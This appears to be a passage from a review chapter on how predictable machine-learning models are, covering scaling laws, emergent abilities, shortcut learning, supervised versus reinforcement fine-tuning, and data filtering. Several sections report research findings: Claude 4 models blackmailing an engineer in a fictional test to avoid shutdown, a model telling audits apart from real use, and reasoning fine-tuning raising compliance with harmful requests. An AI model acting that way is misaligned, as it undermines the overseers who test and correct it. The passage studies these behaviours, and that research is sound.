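C is the amount of computing, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing removes, because the text itself is not fully predictable.

In an invented series of three runs, each with 100 times the computing of the one before, the final losses are 3.200, 2.891 and 2.646. The loss fell by 0.309 and then by 0.245, about 79 per cent as much. Under the formula, every further hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 79 per cent of the previous drop. The next two drops should be 0.195 and 0.155, so a run with 10,000 times the computing of the largest should end at about 2.30. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third run had ended 0.01 lower, the forecast would be about 0.05 lower.

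OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

A more detailed version of the law separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

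L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, but an equally well-known 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that experiments on small models can easily mislead researchers. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 combinations. A law was visible but imprecise with 64, and it became accurate only with 256.

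Loss is predictable in supervised training as well as in training without labels. Researchers first noticed smooth improvement with size in machine translation and speech recognition, which are supervised tasks.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a model's loss can be predictable while its specific abilities are not. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 per cent for the 175-billion-parameter model. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent (guessing gives 25 per cent), and the full 280-billion-parameter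 model scored 60 per cent.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting loss and abilities to predicting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Three-digit sums and questions about a rare drug make up too little of the text to change the average loss much.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also argues that developers may not know what a finished model can do until someone gives it the right input. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. A forecast of the model's storytelling skill would not have covered this.

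In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating the smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such abilities.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers measured performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match jump sharply, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent across three sizes. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A developer who tracked accuracy on single digits could have predicted the improvement.

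*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that smoother measures remove some of the jumps in ability but not others. In some experiments, models that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. In such cases, even a good forecaster could give only the probability that a planned model will have the ability. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, so they still want to predict the all-or-nothing score.

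*Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse, and found that some of these trends reversed at still larger sizes. One such task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the result went against those odds. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Forecasting test scores

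Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely to show a trend, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

Multiple-choice tests might seem easier to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced why they are not, using five families of models and twelve tests. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

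1. The model gives the correct answer a probability among all the text it could write.
2. The tester divides this by the total probability of the listed answers.
3. The tester marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

The researchers measured how closely each step's result correlated with the amount of computing used in training. On a test of school science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the second step, the correlation was that high for only 40 per cent of the questions, and the third step weakened it further.

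Scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2 to 4 per cent, but raises that of one wrong answer from 1 to 5 per cent. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer. A smoother measure, the Brier score, did not solve the problem, which makes it less likely that a better metric would be enough.

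In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that test scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied too much or showed no trend. The results also depended on small choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss. Models trained on one collection of web text seemed to learn a reading task faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but slower when they measured it on computer code. The 39 per cent figure comes from one study's models and tasks, so it may not apply to others.

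More recent methods predict test scores better under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests then followed a simple power law in compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's forecasts for 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier methods had not been tried on harder tests of graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

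Loss seems to predict abilities mainly when models share the same training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. The rule is not exact, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites models with nearly identical loss and substantially different scores. It also gives little help to a developer who filters the training text, because filtering changes the data and so may change the relationship between loss and ability.

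### Forecasting a run from its beginning

Developers can also predict the rest of a training run from its start. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can do this. The researchers collected 682 real runs, 450 from well-documented projects and 232 from users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each forecaster saw the first 20 per cent of a run's curve and predicted its value at eight later points. The 11 language models also saw the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code.

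The skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last known value and 1 for a perfect forecast. For example, if repeating the last value gives an average error of 0.10, a skill score of 0.66 means an average error of about 0.034.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
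| Hugging Face users' runs (mixed) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning was almost as predictable as pretraining, so labels made little difference here. Reward curves were much noisier, and the language models varied widely in how well they forecast them. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value. The Hugging Face runs were hard to forecast mainly because their owners had logged few measurements. Most of the other runs came from large, well-instrumented projects, so the scores on them probably overstate how well forecasters would do on a typical run.

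When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39 per cent. Letting the models write code and search the literature mostly did not help. It changed their skill by at most 0.11 and cost 2 to 18 times as much.

The strongest models could also predict the effect of a change made after the visible part of the loss curve ended. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and, after that point, froze part of the network in half of them. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead when the visible curve ended was right in only 46 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

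Failures were much harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that later failed with 200 similar healthy ones. Just before a failure, with 2 per cent of the training budget to go, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, all but one of the monitors caught at most 41 per cent of failures. The exception tracked the same quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the runs as failures.

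These forecasts predict a single number, so, like the bounds from learning theory, they do not distinguish between models that differ only in their side effects.

### Whether post-training makes a model more predictable

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that post-training, which developers use to make a model do what people ask, makes its behaviour easier to predict in some ways and harder in others. They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science BLOOM. Some were base models, and others had gone through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

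The tests covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule, each with 15 wordings of the instructions. The researchers used a survey to help rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, according to how likely an average person was to fail it. They then sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, such as refusals or text that did not address the question.

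Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers, and their results depended less on how the question was worded. Within a task, models did worse on the questions that people found harder, so human judgement of difficulty helped somewhat in predicting where they would fail, but it did not identify questions that were safe to delegate. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model got 60 per cent right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It showed no clear gain on easy ones, except in science, where its results on the easier questions were near-perfect.

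Post-trained models also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. When a base model replies to a sum with irrelevant text, the user can see that it has failed, but a plausible wrong number is easy to miss. In a second survey, people often accepted incorrect answers as correct. They checked answers reliably only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

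A model can therefore be more accurate and still "less reliable" in the title's sense. An early model that nearly always fails at addition is highly predictable, and nobody relies on it for sums. People are more likely to trust a later model that usually succeeds, but its remaining errors are harder to anticipate.

All 32 models date from 2023 or earlier, and none used the extended reasoning or external tools that are now common. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues gave dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems persisted, but they don't measure how often the failures occurred.

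Post-training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to which of its answers are right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so answers it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and that post-training significantly reduced its calibration. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

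Reinforcement learning may worsen calibration because it rewards responses that score well, whether or not the probabilities behind them are accurate. Next-word training, by contrast, tends to correct miscalibration, as Kalai and colleagues argue. The lost calibration may be recoverable. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), the post-trained model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on medical exam questions. A correction based on a pretrained model's confidence reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

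Newer models appear to behave more consistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 test sessions per model, based on some 1,300 scenarios. In each session, another AI model probed the model's behaviour, and a third scored it. One score measured how similarly the model behaved when testers repeated a scenario or varied it slightly. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview were more consistent than less capable Claude models, and their actions also matched their stated views more closely.

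This kind of consistency makes a model's next response easier to predict from one already observed. However, Anthropic notes that the measure does not show whether a model keeps the same character across unrelated tasks. Opus 4.8 could also easily distinguish the audit's ordinary invented scenarios from real use, so its behaviour in the tests may not fully represent its behaviour elsewhere, although Anthropic found only modest effects from this awareness.

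A model that behaves consistently may still fail to finish a task on some runs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on an educational assessment task in medicine. Most were highly accurate when they completed it, but several that performed perfectly in one run failed outright in another. A hospital or school that tested such a model only once could easily have concluded that it was dependable.

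### What comparisons of released models leave open

Anthropic observes that consistency has risen together with capability, but this does not show that capability caused the increase. A new model usually differs from the last in size, pretraining data and post-training, any of which could be responsible. The same problem affects OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had both added safety training and built a more capable model.

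*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift test scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. It also cites evidence that training on tasks like those in a test can make progress on the test look more predictable. If newer models have had more of this training, a smooth trend in scores may partly reflect that increase.

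Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that most families contain too few models to study post-training systematically. Zhou and colleagues had nine pairs in which a base model and its post-trained version shared pretraining. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers than their base versions, so size alone does not explain the shift.

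The six BLOOM pairs are the most useful for judging supervised training because their post-training consisted only of fine-tuning on many tasks, while the three LLaMA pairs also went through reinforcement learning and safety training. But fine-tuning also gave the BLOOM models new material, so even these pairs are not enough to establish that supplied answers caused the change. A fair test would have to teach the same material with and without supplied answers.

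## Experiments that keep the subject the same and change the kind of training

Image recognition comes closest to such a test, because researchers can train networks on similar photographs with or without labels and compare which pictures they get wrong. This is harder to do with language models.

### Shortcuts in supervised classifiers

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a well-known case in which a classifier told huskies from wolves reasonably well by using the snow in the background. The same review describes a study of 158,323 X-ray scans from three institutions, in which a network that seemed good at detecting pneumonia relied on spurious correlations. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reports that medical networks also rely on hospital identifiers and the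 properties of particular scanners.

Shortcuts arise because the loss depends only on the answers, not on how the network reached them. Suppose 95 per cent of the wolves in a labelled collection of photographs stand in snow and 95 per cent of the huskies don't. A network that detects only snow gets 95 per cent of the collection right, and about 95 per cent of held-out photographs from the same source. If someone photographs huskies in snow and wolves on grass, the network gets every picture wrong. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

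Labels may lead a network to rely on irrelevant differences between pictures. The label "wolf" only marks a picture as belonging to a different group from the huskies, so the network can use any difference between the groups to separate them. One might expect a network that learns from the pictures alone to learn more about the animal.

### Similar errors with and without labels

An early test went against that expectation. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones, at a time when self-supervised networks had only just caught up with supervised ones on ImageNet. The self-supervised networks were trained by contrastive learning, in which a program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains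 the network to represent the copies similarly and other photographs differently. A simple classifier, trained with labels, then turns the representation into an answer.

The team measured whether two networks failed on the same pictures. Suppose that each gets 80 per cent right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, the error consistency is

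κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.32. Self-supervised networks agreed with supervised ones as closely as networks of the same kind agreed with each other, and much more closely than either kind agreed with people.

Both kinds of network also failed in the same odd ways. As the team added more noise to the pictures, people spread their mistakes over many categories, but the networks increasingly put every picture in a single category. This was "knife" for one supervised network and "clock" for three self-supervised ones. When a picture combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most networks of both kinds classified it by texture.

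SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods, coped much better with some distortions. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to its objective or its way of altering the photographs. The comparison was also uneven, because all eight self-supervised networks used the ResNet-50 design, while the supervised ones used many designs.

### A flaw that every later application inherits

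Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) later compared a supervised network with others of the same design in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's unconscious cues. The team's main concern was that people build many other systems on unsupervised models, so a shortcut in one model can spread to every system built on it.

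Kauffmann and colleagues' medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model of medical images built on OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. They count this training as unsupervised because nobody wrote the text as labels for a task, but the text still gives CLIP more human guidance than pictures alone would.

The team trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined a large older collection, which had no COVID cases, with a small public collection of scans with and without COVID. The classifier's accuracy on test scans was 88.6 per cent, with each class weighted equally. It was right about every scan from the older collection but raised false alarms on 10 of the 25 COVID-free scans (40 per cent) from the small collection, a problem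 that is not visible from the overall accuracy.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP itself. The model represents each scan as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two scans is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The researchers used a method called BiLRP to trace this sum back through the network. At each layer, BiLRP divides the sum among pairs of neurons, one for each scan, in proportion to each pair's contribution, until it reaches pairs of patches in the two images. For pairs of scans from COVID patients, the similarity came largely from written annotations on both images, not from the lungs. BiLRP did not need diagnosis labels or a record of where each scan came from, so a developer could run it before building any application.

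PubMedCLIP had inherited the flaw from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the team works. CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. The team tested the consequences with ImageNet photographs of trucks and fish. They added the logo to every truck picture and kept only the fish pictures that also showed people, because several models responded to the people and not the fish.

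| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, corrected for text | 85.2% | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

To correct CLIP, the team removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy on trucks without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Correcting the shared model can benefit every application built on it, without having to repeat the correction for each classifier. The truck result doesn't show how much the method would reduce false alarms on X-rays.

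The same problem appeared in factory inspection, where a detector learns from pictures of good products and flags anything unusual. One simple detector missed 4 per cent of defects in the original test. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed away fine-grained noise, the detector missed 26 per cent because it had relied partly on that noise. Blurring the images before they reached the detector almost eliminated the drop in its overall score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it examined sometimes used irrelevant cues, each in its own way.

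Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. Their explanations are plausible. Text and faces help CLIP match pictures to captions, and a person in the middle of a photograph usually remains in view after the cropping that SimCLR and Barlow Twins use. Someone who knew the objective could have guessed these weaknesses in advance. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so its results don't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The supervised network wasn't always the most stable either, since its accuracy on trucks fell slightly more than that of SimCLR or Barlow Twins. Whether a network was trained with labels is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take a shortcut.

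### Teaching a model what to do, or why

A language model can similarly learn to behave well in one type of test without behaving well elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

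The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of case, with ethical reasoning in the response | about 30 million | about 3% |
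| More cases with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the cases closest to the tests was surprisingly ineffective, even though every example showed an assistant refusing the unethical option. To get better responses, the team had a model write them under extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty and opposing deception, then removed the instructions before training. In the new examples, the assistant made the same choices but explained them more often.

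In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses what to do. The user might, for instance, be tempted to get round a rule to achieve something reasonable. Claude drafted these responses and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the responses, not the choice of subject.

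A separate automated audit covered a wider range of misconduct and gave a different ranking from the original tests. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall. Training on cases like the tests reduced misconduct on the tests but not in the audit, so a developer who relied on the test scores would have overestimated the model's safety. Anthropic had used such cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

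The team also tried next-word training on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, training on the constitution documents improved the results of a lighter version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The 19 per cent can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent for advice, because the starting points and tests were different.

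One part of the study does compare the same material with and without supplied answers. For each set of documents, Kutasov and colleagues made a second version in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document, lightly reworded. The model learned the constitution's contents better from the plain documents and made up fewer facts. On open-ended questions, which test behaviour more than memory, the plain documents were only slightly better. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while conversations may also teach the assistant to invent answers to questions about unfamiliar subjects.

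They add that reinforcement learning on the same scenarios, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to supervised fine-tuning. In other reinforcement learning runs, they kept the users' requests fixed but added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the dilemma tests improved faster. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues report that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they trained on different documents beforehand.

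These experiments used smaller Claude models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The results still show that training examples can closely match a test and yet be a poor way to teach the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

The best-known claim about the kind of training is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. The team took a Llama model that accepts text and images and trained it on two tasks. One was a card game in which it had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, and the other was following directions through city streets.

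The researchers gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then trained one copy with more supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing. They then tested both copies with either the rules or the pictures changed. In the card game, for example, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new values. The table gives success rates for the card game and, in the first two navigation rows, the share of individual steps that were right.

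| Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, "left" and "right" instead of compass points | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with photographs, same change | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as pictures, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
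| Navigation with photographs, other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The direction is the same in every row, but after reinforcement learning the model still failed about 85 per cent of card games with new values. Reinforcement learning also depended on a first round of supervised fine-tuning. Without it, the model's answers were too disorganised to score, and every attempt at reinforcement learning failed. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rules if the model had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

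The model also got feedback from a checking program and could revise its answer. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning raised success on the text card game under the new rules by 5.99 percentage points. With one round and the same amount of computing, the gain was 0.48 points. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from practice at correcting mistakes.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of supervised fine-tuning and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In their training prompts, the moves were always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they asked for numbers instead in a test prompt, the fine-tuned model kept answering with the words from training.

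To confirm this, the team built a version of the test that asked for numbers but still marked the old words as correct. The model scored almost as well as in training, so it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instructions. Every training example had the same instructions, so the model could reach a low loss without using them. The same mechanism led the wolf classifier to rely on snow in the background. Someone who checked which parts of the prompts never changed could have predicted the failure.

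The team then varied the words for the moves, added written reasoning to the answers, or did both. These are Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on Sokoban.

| Training | Original commands | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed commands | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers only, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Reasoning, fixed commands | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 40% |
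| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the instructions alone barely helped in the card game. When the picture cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the same model succeeded 6 per cent of the time after training on answers with fixed instructions and 7 per cent with varied ones. When the examples with varied instructions also included reasoning, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent after reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning examples came from another model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning on each task. Lin and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

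Training time matters too, because researchers who stop early may wrongly conclude that a model can't generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in some other subjects and become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, and its score for following instructions from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent.

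The outcome depended on the quality of the examples. When the team kept the same questions and training method but replaced the machine-written solutions with short human ones of mixed quality, the science score fell to 38.4 per cent, below where it had started. Training on long reasoning about a simple number game raised the score to 53.0 per cent, although the game contains no science. The starting model also mattered, since a version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same mathematics data. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), likewise finds that results depend on the length of training, the learning rate and the model's capability.

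In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues questioned whether earlier comparisons had used equal amounts of data. In their reinforcement learning run, the model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while a typical fine-tuning set has one answer per problem. With one answer per problem, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on other kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers closed it fully, perhaps because many of their steps were still right.

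Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of its examples came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger training sets help because they include more of the rare methods for solving a problem. They had another model label the methods in each solution, and found that models trained on more attempts used the rare methods more often in other subjects.

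Some results still favour reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), it consistently beat supervised fine-tuning at legal translation. The paper also cites an 8-percentage-point advantage on unfamiliar medical questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts a gap for models that handle images and text, but attributes it to data and tries to narrow it by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

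### A side effect of better reasoning

Most of these studies measured how well a skill carried over to other tasks. Ren and colleagues also tested whether their models would answer harmful requests. They compared two sets of mathematics examples that had the same questions and final solutions, but only one set included the long reasoning before each solution.

Models trained with the long reasoning complied with harmful requests much more often than before. Training on the final solutions alone had a much smaller effect. After training with the reasoning, 67.3 per cent of responses to harmful requests contained an excuse for helping, such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0 per cent after training on the solutions alone and 6.3 per cent before training. A developer who checked every training example would have found only correct mathematics. Ren and colleagues suspect that the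 models had learned to keep looking for a way round any obstacle, including their own refusals.

### Labels, objective or data

Of the three explanations, the content and variety of the data best account for the differences between language models. Supervised fine-tuning went from failing to succeeding when only the examples changed, with answers supplied in every case. The evidence is less clear for images, where the objective seems to influence which shortcut a network uses.

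The objective probably also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task about equally well and found that reinforcement learning preserved their earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did. Models forgot more the further their probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. Reinforcement learning tends to make small changes because it strengthens responses that the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model further because trainers can choose text very unlike its own.

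But reinforcement learning also produces its own training data, so changing the objective changes the examples too. When Hou and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, used those examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of the difference in generalisation disappeared. Their models may have benefited indirectly from the reinforcement learning that produced the examples. A better-controlled experiment would use reasoning from people or from models trained without reinforcement learning, and give both methods the same variety of prompts, number of examples and amount of computing. It would also have to test behaviour outside the subject, since mathematics scores did not reveal the change in how Ren's models handled harmful requests.

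## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge from the training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training text more easily than that of the training method. They can train two models from scratch with the same design, objective and number of tokens, but leave one subject out of the second model's text. Several teams have done this with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, mainly to make models safer. Their experiments also test the prediction that a model cannot do what it had no chance to learn.

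### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered pretraining text to remove material on an area of biology related to biological weapons. It used two stages because pretraining text can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and having a strong language model read them all would cost too much.

The first stage was a keyword search, which took little compute. The team used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the target subject, and kept 6,178 of the terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set.

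In the second stage, a classifier that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples estimated the probability that each passage in the remaining documents belonged to the target subject. The team removed every document with a passage that scored above about 1 per cent, so they discarded many documents that the classifier rated as very probably harmless. Raising this threshold to 50 per cent cut the share removed from the midtraining text from 4.96 to 2.02 per cent. Building and running both stages added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

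Filters make many mistakes when the subject is rare. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous. A keyword search flags 98 per cent of the dangerous documents and 8 per cent of the harmless ones, which is 980 dangerous documents and 79,920 harmless ones. In general, if a share π of the documents is dangerous, and the filter flags a share r of the dangerous documents and a share f of the harmless ones, then

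dangerous share of flagged documents = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Only 1.2 per cent of the documents here are dangerous. If one in ten were, the same keyword search would be correct about 58 per cent of the time.

A classifier can then sort the flagged documents. Suppose that at a low threshold it removes 95 per cent of the dangerous documents and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while at a high threshold it removes 80 per cent of the dangerous documents and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

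| Filter (invented example) | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 980 | 20 | 79,920 |
| Keywords, then classifier with a low threshold | 931 | 69 | 3,996 |
| Keywords, then classifier with a high threshold | 784 | 216 | 400 |

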